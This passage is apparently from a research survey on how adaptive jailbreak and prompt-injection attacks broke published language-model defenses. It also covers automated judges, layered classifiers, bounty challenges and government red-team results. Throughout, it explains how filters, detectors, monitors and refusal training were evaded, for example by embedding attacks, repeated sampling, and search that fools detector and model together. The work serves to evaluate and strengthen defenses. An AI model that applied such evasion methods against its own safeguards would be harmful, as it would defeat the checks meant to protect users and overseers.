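The 1% figure overstates Spotlighting's protection because it comes from a model on which the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time without the defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so there was little protection for an adaptive attack to remove. It helped more on GPT-5 Mini, where it cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%.

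RPO, the third prompting defense, targets jailbreaks. It adds text to the prompt that an automatic search found to make known jailbreaks fail. On HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and gradient search attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

All three defenses resemble the input transformations of 2018, which cropped or compressed an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Those transformations failed once attackers included the extra step in their search for adversarial images, and the same approach worked against these three defenses.

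### Training on known attacks

StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain a model on examples of prompt injection so that it learns to ignore instructions in outside data. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search reached 96%. StruQ failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. They compare these failures to early adversarial training on images, when networks trained on weak or precomputed attacks did not learn to resist stronger ones.

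Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed the defense in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* to avoid depending on particular attacks. A model trained to refuse can still write a harmful answer if an attack gets past the refusal, so they retrained models to break down while writing one. They reasoned that a harmful answer has to come from the same internal signals whatever the attack, so disrupting those signals should also stop attacks nobody has thought of yet.

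The method uses one set of harmful answers and one set of ordinary conversations. Write h for the original model's internal signals on a text, which form a long list of numbers, and h′ for the retrained model's signals on the same text. Training reduces

$$L = c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_s, h'_s)\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_r - h'_r\rVert_2$$

where s marks harmful texts and r marks ordinary ones. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two signals, for example, (3, 4) might become (4, −3), and the cosine would be (12 − 12)/25 = 0. The first term pushes the signals for harmful text away from their old direction, while the second keeps the signals for ordinary text where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

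For one version of Llama 3, the average attack success rate over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and scores for general ability barely changed. One test was an embedding attack. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and an attacker with the weights can change those numbers directly, without being limited to real words. Zou and colleagues reported that this attack worked on only 9.6% of requests to the Llama model and 15.7% of those to a Mistral model.

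A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both figures to 100%. They first changed the optimizer and chose a better starting point, which raised the rates to 51.7% and 57.2% without extra computation. They then collected 20 answers per request during the attack and counted the request as broken if any answer was harmful, so part of the remaining increase came from giving the attacker more chances. The Circuit Breakers team had published its code and models, and helped with the re-evaluation.

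An embedding attack requires the model's weights, so this result did not show that an ordinary user could get past Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues came closer to showing that with a reinforcement learning attacker that used normal text and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench, although it still relied on the model's word probabilities for guidance. The inventors' argument had not ruled out such an attack, because disrupting the signals behind the harmful answers in a training set does not guarantee that the model has no other way to produce similar answers.

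### Filters and hidden checks

Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks to flag likely attacks in incoming text. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four. It succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, but PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard's advantage would last if its developers tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

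The vision counterparts are the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated in 2017. A detector is another neural network, so the attacker looks for an input that fools both the detector and the model it protects.

Two other defenses rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the word. In its original evaluation, it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement learning attacker got past it in every trial and made the protected model perform the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

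MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless stand-in for the user's request. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times, because that action probably came from the outside material. On a Llama 3.3 model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about MELON and in 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. MELON closely resembles the defense from "The Odds are Odd", which compared a classifier's scores with and without noise and failed once attackers looked for pictures that passed the comparison.

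### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare the contestants with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The contestants collectively succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two, so in 2025 the search was roughly as good as a skilled individual.

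Single attempts failed much more often than these totals suggest. On GPT-5 Mini, between 0.2% and 1.3% of the contestants' submissions succeeded with a defense in place, and about the same share succeeded without one. MELON made a clearer difference on the one task used to test it, cutting the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. MELON is still broken by the strict standard, but a company might find it worth using.

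### How far the twelve failures apply to jailbreaks

Only two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, faced jailbreaks, while the other ten faced prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) points out that refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but an agent that meets an injected instruction still has to finish its user's task. A jailbreak defense can therefore rely more on refusal. Still, both jailbreak defenses failed at least 98% of the time, so this small sample gives no sign that jailbreaks are easier to stop.

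Nasr and colleagues tested a few pairs of defenses but mostly tested them one at a time, whereas companies combine them. With PIGuard in place, 61% of attacks got through on an ordinary Llama 3.3 model and 64% on MetaSecAlign, a version of the same model trained against prompt injection, so adding the second defense did not help. No combination included account checks or monitoring, which might detect someone making hundreds of similar attempts.

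They also set no limit in principle on the attacker's computing power, which could make the defenses look weaker than they would be against a typical attacker. In practice, when the search succeeded, it needed few queries, with a median of between 13 and 110 before the first success, depending on the model and defense. A patient person could send that many by hand, though a language model with a large reasoning budget chose these queries.

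The twelve defenses do not include systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside material, so the material cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because the researchers' own attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do.

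### Two earlier re-evaluations

A smaller study from earlier in 2025 gave attackers more access and reached a similar result. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) used white-box gradient attacks and 100 test cases to test eight defenses on agents built from two small open models. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. One fine-tuned detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

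Some of this increase came from the attack being stronger in general. The original injections worked only 9% of the time on the undefended Llama agent, so a success rate above 50% is a large rise whatever the defense contributed. The method may also not carry over to current systems. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, cite recent evidence that optimization-based attacks are less effective on larger and newer models.

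Defenses can fail because harmful output is poorly defined or because the system does not enforce the definition. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested enforcement separately by using an unambiguous definition: an output is forbidden if it contains the word "purple". They applied standard defenses to three small open models and asked questions that invite the word. The table shows how often the models avoided it, as a range across the three.

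| Defense | Ordinary questions | Attacks made for an earlier version of the model | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99–100% | 100% | 0–9% |
| Rewording the input | 100% | 100% | 10–38% |
| Example refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Filter for improbable text | 100% | 100% | 0–24% |

These defenses could not reliably enforce even a one-word rule. The result is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it looks, because Kim and colleagues trained each model on only ten ready-made attacks, which is much weaker than generating new ones throughout training. Training also made attacks take more steps. On one model, the attacker's search took 100 steps before any defense, 500 after fine-tuning and 2,300 after adversarial training.

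An output filter can stop a model from saying "purple" by blocking any answer that contains the word. The remaining difficulty is defining what to block. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's automated judge as an output filter on a harmless reading comprehension test, it rejected 64% of the model's answers. Output filters are therefore most promising where a developer can state exactly what the model must not produce, which is seldom possible for dangerous advice.

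### Warning signs that carry over from vision

Relying on static evaluations is the most common of the old mistakes, and it continued in 2026. *AlcaTRAz* (September 2026), a jailbreak defense, openly reports results only for fixed attacks and does not claim robustness against an attacker who knows the defense's rule.

The original results for Circuit Breakers contained two of the signs that suggest gradient masking. First, as Schwinn and Geisler noticed, an embedding attack with no limit on its changes fell far short of 100% success. An improved version of the attack reached 100% on three models without Circuit Breakers. Second, a black-box attack, which only sends text and reads replies, did better than the white-box embedding attack. On the Mistral model, Zou and colleagues recorded 23.3% success for the black-box attack and 15.7% for the embedding attack. The embedding attack can set the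 model's input numbers to match any text, so it should have done at least as well.

Their results also show attacks that did worse than no attack. The Llama model with refusal training alone answered 12.4% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 8.3% of requests in hand-written jailbreaks and 3.7% of requests in jailbreaks produced by one automated method. An attacker would do better to send the plain request, so these two tests provide little evidence of how the model would fare against someone trying hard. The rise to 100% accuracy in Carlini's recorded example is a similar warning sign.

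In vision, another sign was that random guessing found errors when a gradient attack did not. The equivalent for language models is asking the same question many times. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, and Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that repeated sampling alone can often break leading models. Most evaluations instead have the model always pick its most probable next word, which gives one answer per prompt and hides failures that further tries would reveal.

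Even a long list of attacks can also overstate a defense's robustness if the attacks are similar. According to Beyer and colleagues, most competitive automated attacks try to make the model begin its answer with a set phrase, so a defense can do well by resisting that phrase. In tests by Zou and colleagues, one such attack succeeded on 7.8% of requests to R2D2, a model adversarially trained against it. Two attacks that use a language model to rewrite the request succeeded on 60% and 69%.

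In tests of *GuardrailAgent*, a jailbreak defense from November 2026, an adaptive attack did no better than an ordinary one, the same warning sign that Tramèr and colleagues found in Mixup inference. The attack swapped in synonyms to avoid resembling known jailbreaks, and the defense's overall detection rate went up. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) suggests that such rewording may also weaken patterns that another part of the defense relies on, but that should make detection less likely. A real attacker would not keep changes that made detection more likely, so the test shows little about robustness.

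### Checks that text does not allow

Jailbreaks have no limit on how much the attacker can change the input, so a tester cannot raise that limit to see whether attacks succeed more often. The nearest substitute is to give the attacker more queries or computing power, but Beyer and colleagues found that most papers report results for a single budget, usually the one with the highest success rate.

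The test with unlimited changes is also harder to use on text, because no text is certain to make a chatbot produce harmful advice, whereas replacing a whole picture is certain to fool a classifier. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that even unconstrained attacks on text need considerable human effort, so an attack can fail because the model is strong or because the attacker is weak. Attacking embeddings instead of text allows a similar test, but only for people who have the model's weights.

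Language model researchers also lack an equivalent of AutoAttack. Most groups that build strong adaptive attackers keep the code private for fear of misuse, so others cannot rerun the attacks on new models. Kurakin and colleagues found only one reproducible open-source attacker for prompt injection, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Their own attacker succeeded in 6, using at most 25 queries each.

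Schwinn and colleagues predicted in February 2025 that outsiders would re-evaluate fewer defenses than they had in vision, because attacks on language models take so much time and computation. Eight months later, a team drawn largely from three leading AI companies broke twelve language model defenses. The prediction may still hold for university researchers, and the team's makeup suggests that weak defenses could go unchallenged for longer when companies have no reason to test them.

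### Unreliable judges

Automated judges introduce errors that image researchers did not have to deal with. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares a purpose-built classifier with three general language models acting as judges. The classifier caught 97% of harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The language models caught between 6% and 65% of harmful answers. If half of a model's answers were harmful, the worst language model judge would flag about 3% of all answers and the best about 33%, before counting false alarms.

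Attackers can also fool judges directly. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer changed the language models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. The purpose-built classifier resisted this, but a white-box attack reversed 21 of 30 verdicts that the classifier had reached confidently and correctly. Human checkers reviewed 80 reversed verdicts and found that every answer still contained the harmful material. A product that uses such a judge as an output filter would have the same weakness.

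Judges can distort comparisons even when no attack targets them. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million answers, and the implied success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and up to 24 for some models. They also cite evidence that judges raise more false alarms on models with Circuit Breakers. This matters for the 100% result against that defense because part of the attacker's reward came from HarmBench's judge. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which largely answers the concern. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that without such checks, nobody can tell whether a new attack works better or only exploits the judge better.

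Repeated attempts make false alarms much more serious. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then has a chance of

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

of recording at least one success against a model that never does anything wrong. This error makes defenses look weaker, while a judge that misses harmful answers makes them look stronger, so the bias has no consistent direction.

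Ordinary noise adds to the problem. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues also ran one attack on one model with several reasonable technical settings, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system prompt lowered it to 47%. Errors this large would hide yearly gains as small as those in the later years of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but they cannot explain a rise from 2% to 96%, especially on AgentDojo, where the test is whether the agent took a particular action. Beyer and colleagues mention the counterargument that machine learning has often advanced despite poor measurements. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, found that 20 of 28 earlier studies relied on attack success rate alone.

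### Defenses that held up in 2026

In June 2026, He et al. retested seven of the twelve defenses that Nasr et al. had attacked, covering four approaches, on two small open models. On one model, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 points. These increases are much smaller than those Nasr et al. found in 2025, even though He et al. ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. Both studies found that static attacks understate the defenses' vulnerability, but their estimates of how much differ because they used different models, attackers and budgets.

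The same team then trained its own defense, RETA, which has the agent reason about whether each action follows from the user's request. During training, the team rewarded a simulated attacker for the variety of its attacks as well as their success. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against RETA, with average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models.

On 40 cases, those averages correspond to seven and nine successes in 240 runs. AutoAttack's stricter rule counts a case as broken if any attack succeeds. Under that rule, RETA's failure rate on the first model would be 17.5% if each of the seven successes came from a different case. That would still be far lower than the rates for most earlier defenses, but RETA's developers ran the attacks themselves, as the inventors of many failed vision defenses had done.

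Defenses outside the model have the strongest results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine configurations meant to protect secrets from an attacker who learned from failed attempts over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. As with "purple", the developer knew exactly what the output must not contain.

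*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on what untrusted text can authorize and adds a second defense that its developers could only test empirically. The proved limit held against all 12 attempts to get around it. The second defense blocked 94% of a static set of attacks and did modestly worse against adaptive ones. Certified vision defenses followed the same pattern, with guarantees that held but covered only part of what users wanted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether CaMeL and similar systems can resist a strong, optimized attack, and sets out a protocol for testing this.

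Models themselves have also become harder to attack. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that attacks collected in an earlier public contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They describe human red teaming as close to saturation. But reusing old attacks on new models is a static test, so they built an adaptive attacker from 16 cooperating agents and ran it on 100 scenarios with Google's external defenses switched off.

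With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attack was:

| Target model | After 150 queries | After up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Three open-weight models | 1–5% | 1% |

The rise from 3% to 87% against the same attacker is strong evidence that resistance to prompt injection was still improving in 2026, although Argon is also a more capable kind of model than the Flash series. The attacker tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. A model has less reason to resist these than theft or sabotage, so the rates may understate protection against real crimes.

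However, resistance depended heavily on the attacker. In the main comparison, the three Flash models found no successful attack on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 after roughly twice as many. A developer who had tested Argon only with the weaker models might have concluded that prompt injection was solved.

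## Red teaming of deployed safeguards across model generations

Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models with Google's external defenses switched off. Customers use the models with those defenses on, so an attacker has to get past the whole system. Companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute run red-team tests on the whole system. These tests are the best evidence of how hard a jailbreak is in practice, although many of the details are private.

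### How a hosted system handles a request

OpenAI released three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, describes what happens to a request, such as one for help growing a dangerous virus.

1. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation has to do with biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If not, the slower monitor doesn't run.
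2. The model may refuse. OpenAI trains it to turn down such requests, including attempted jailbreaks.
3. If Sol or Terra starts to answer, activation classifiers check the model's internal signals as it writes. When the signals suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has cleared the answer or blocked it.
4. A "safety reasoner", a language model trained to apply OpenAI's rules, works out what kind of threat a flagged answer poses, if any, and blocks it if the risk is high.
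5. Other software looks for patterns across the account's conversations. An account that crosses a threshold gets a closer automated review and sometimes a human one, and OpenAI can restrict or ban it.
6. If someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tries the same attack again.

Account checks also let OpenAI allow vetted security researchers and biology organizations to request more than the public can. This makes it easier to tell apart a chemistry teacher and a poisoner who send the same question, because the company has information about the user as well as the question.

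A company can patch a hosted language model's safeguards at any time. The vision defense literature has no equivalent, because published image classifiers did not change and an attack that beat one kept working. It is uncertain whether a patch stops only the reported attack or also similar ones.

### The arithmetic of layers

An attack has to pass every layer, so adding layers can help a great deal. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

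$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Independence means that an attack that fools one filter is no more likely than any other attack to fool the next. Filters trained on similar examples may not be independent at all.

Suppose that 5% of attacks are of a kind that all three filters miss. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other attacks. The share that gets past all three is then

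$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501$$

which is fifty times as many as before. An attacker who discovers the shared weakness can also keep using it, and for that attacker the three filters offer almost no protection.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show how large the effect can be. The company ran its monitoring system on difficult examples and reported how many it caught from the user's prompt, from the model's response, and overall. The table lists the corresponding miss rates, along with the overall miss rate expected if the two checks failed independently.

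| Topic | Prompt check missed | Response check missed | Both would miss, if independent | System missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

If an example counts as caught when either check flags it, the system missed about four times as many examples as independent checks would have. In cybersecurity, the prompt check added almost nothing to the response check. Both checks rely on the same kind of monitor, so some overlap is unsurprising. OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers to make their mistakes less alike.

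Account bans limit the number of attempts an attacker can make from each account. If a system misses 0.1% of varied attempts, an attacker who makes 2,000 has an 86% chance of at least one success. If the company bans each account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance per account is 2%, and the attacker needs about 100 accounts to make 2,000 attempts. Bans alone do not make a layered system secure, and researchers have defeated layered pipelines in tests.

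### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are among the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them, starting from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A version of Claude without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every harmless and harmful category. The researchers expand this set by translating the examples, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they use a model to generate further attacks. They also add ordinary conversations so that the filters don't learn to block everything that mentions chemistry. When a new danger comes up, they can add it to the constitution and generate new examples.

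They train two filters on this material, one for requests and one for answers. The output filter has to work before the answer is complete, because users expect to see text as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates the chance that the full answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues tested the filters on thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these with refusal training alone and more than 95% with the filters. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The evaluation was static, although the jailbreaks included kinds left out of training and some designed to get around filters.

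In another test, the researchers measured what each layer contributed by running a sample of attacks that people had written against an early version on several setups. The attacks worked 16% of the time on a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The first figure is low probably because attackers had altered the questions so much that even the model without safeguards often didn't give the forbidden answer. Refusal training stopped very few attacks, while the input filter stopped six out of seven of those that remained and the output filter stopped three quarters of the rest.

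### The bounty and the public challenge

People had attacked the early version through a bounty program that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 people, and estimated that the roughly 183 who took an active part spent 4,720 hours on it. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of their 113 reports met this standard for all ten questions, although nine met it for more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report met the standard for more than five.

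Some of the best reports succeeded more because of weaknesses in the automated grader than because they got past the filters. One seemed to be a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a programming error that let some text through after the output filter had flagged it. The filter had worked, but a customer would still have received the text.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is much less useful to someone attempting a long process. As an illustration, they give each of ten steps an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, so the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. But a patient attacker could retry the steps that failed and look some of them up elsewhere.

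The main weakness of the bounty result is that the early version refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude's website, too much for any commercial product. The filters had become much less restrictive by February 2025, when Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that covered chemical weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same work, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over a week trying to get the system to answer eight questions. The system held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic judged borderline. The four shared $55,000.

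Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. A grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so attackers could keep working on the same target. Even so, the filters did poorly by the strict standard of vision research, though respectably as protection against a lone amateur, since participants found a universal jailbreak after 3,700 hours of combined effort.

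### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers later found more weaknesses in the two-filter design. The output filter checked answers without the requests that had prompted them, and some answers look harmless when read alone. The team replaced both filters with one that checks the whole exchange.

Two attacks on the old design made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker using them would get fewer refusals but worse advice. Because the two attacks differed so much in their effect, Cunningham and colleagues expect that people can find attacks that reduce the model's accuracy less.

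Checking whole exchanges with a larger filter cost half as much again as the old design. To save money, the team put a cheaper filter in front and sent only suspicious exchanges on to the expensive one. The cost is then

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap filter, c₂ that of the expensive one, and f the share of traffic passed on. In the first attempt, the cheap filter cost a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times c₂.

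They then replaced the first-stage filter with a linear probe, which uses almost no extra compute because it takes a weighted sum of signals the model already produces as it writes. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the total compute fell to about 0.055 times c₂, an eighth of what it had been.

Training the probe raised a problem that affects any filter working on unfinished text. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but many harmful exchanges begin innocently. If the same opening appears in a harmful example and a harmless one, ordinary training pushes the probe to rate it as 50% likely to be harmful. The team avoided this by weighting each position t in the text by

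$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

where z is the probe's score, averaged over the last few tokens, and τ is a setting that they fixed at 1. If the innocent opening scores −3 and a later passage scores 2, the weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. The opening then hardly affects training, and the probe can go on treating it as harmless.

The probe also made the system more robust. Its scores correlated less with a filter's scores than two filters' scores did with each other, so combining the probe with a filter caught more attacks than combining two filters. The team measured this, however, on a fixed collection of about 7,000 old attack attempts. For exchanges that the probe passes on, the final system averages the probe's and filter's scores with nearly equal weight.

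Red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Cost relative to the old design | Ordinary traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
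| Old design, two filters | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Whole-exchange filter | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The new design is clearly cheaper, adding about 1% to the cost of running the model if the old one still added about a quarter. The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but in their own comparison the old design refused only 0.073%.

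The evidence for better robustness is weaker than the last column suggests. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team notes that its final system had the longest minimum time to a flaw, at 30 hours, but that figure comes from a single case, while the old design's is the shortest of thirteen. The four universal jailbreaks of the old design took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one found for the whole-exchange filter took 100 hours.

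Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants also found none for the two-stage version without the probe, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak therefore shows only that its participants didn't find one in the time they had.

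### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from several companies, which makes its results more useful for following progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for questions on biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes on the older system, because a publicly known method worked, and more than seven hours on the newer one, where they had to develop their own method.

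This fortyfold increase in effort is the clearest sign of progress in any of these tests, but it is based on only two measurements. The Institute doesn't name the systems, and they may come from different companies. If so, part of the increase may reflect how much one company cared about biological misuse rather than progress during the six months between them.

The Institute's other results make this a serious possibility. Basic, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The same model could be far easier to jailbreak on other topics than on biology, since companies often build monitors for only one topic. Some malicious requests needed no jailbreak, and open-weight models were quick to jailbreak.

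The Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems reliably gave forbidden answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The Institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with how often attacks collected in a public contest succeeded against those models. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Howe and colleagues had found much the same for model size in experiments with small open models. The Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses. If so, jailbreak resistance will not rise automatically as models improve, but a company can raise it quickly by putting in more effort.

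The Institute still sees some value in safeguards that only delay an attacker. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls over time, so sooner or later someone will offer that ability without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and companies time to prepare, which the Institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

### Fable 5 and the export controls

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) describes US export controls linked to a jailbreak. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, from Claude Fable 5 and a more tightly restricted model, Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to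 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The speed and openness of a patch can therefore matter as much as the flaw.

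Inventors of vision defenses risked little more than their reputations when someone broke their work, whereas Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks. A penalty that large gives companies a strong reason to invest in safeguards, but it may also make them more reluctant to disclose the jailbreaks they find.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The Institute's tests of OpenAI's models in 2026 focused on cyberattacks. The news site The Decoder reported that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying how well the final version worked.

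For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added the activation classifiers and ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% for the normal model. With the safeguards on, the attack's success rate was 10%. Further changes reduced it to zero, but that result covers only this one attack, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the changes.

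The Institute then tested the system over several rounds, with OpenAI making fixes after each, and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests every time. According to OpenAI, these were "often developed within hours" and seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but the Institute expects to find similar ones with further testing.

The Institute had far more access than an ordinary attacker. It could read the safety reasoner's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers labeled each attempt. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI had also given it models with some guardrails removed and switched off some protections so that it could test others separately. An outsider would need longer, perhaps much longer, but a determined group of criminals wouldn't have to stop when the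 testing period ended.

These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier series, because the rise from ten minutes to seven hours was for biology, while the six hours for GPT-5.5 and the "hours" for GPT-5.6 were for cyberattacks. Biology is one of the most heavily defended topics, and cybersecurity has many more legitimate users whom a strict filter would annoy. Similar times in 2025 and 2026 could therefore mean either that cybersecurity defenses had improved or that progress had slowed.

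### GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI put more of its effort into the model's own refusals. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often several models refused a fixed set of jailbreaks with no outside filters. The refusal rate rose from 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% for Astra on high-risk biology, and from 59.0% to 91.5% on cybersecurity.

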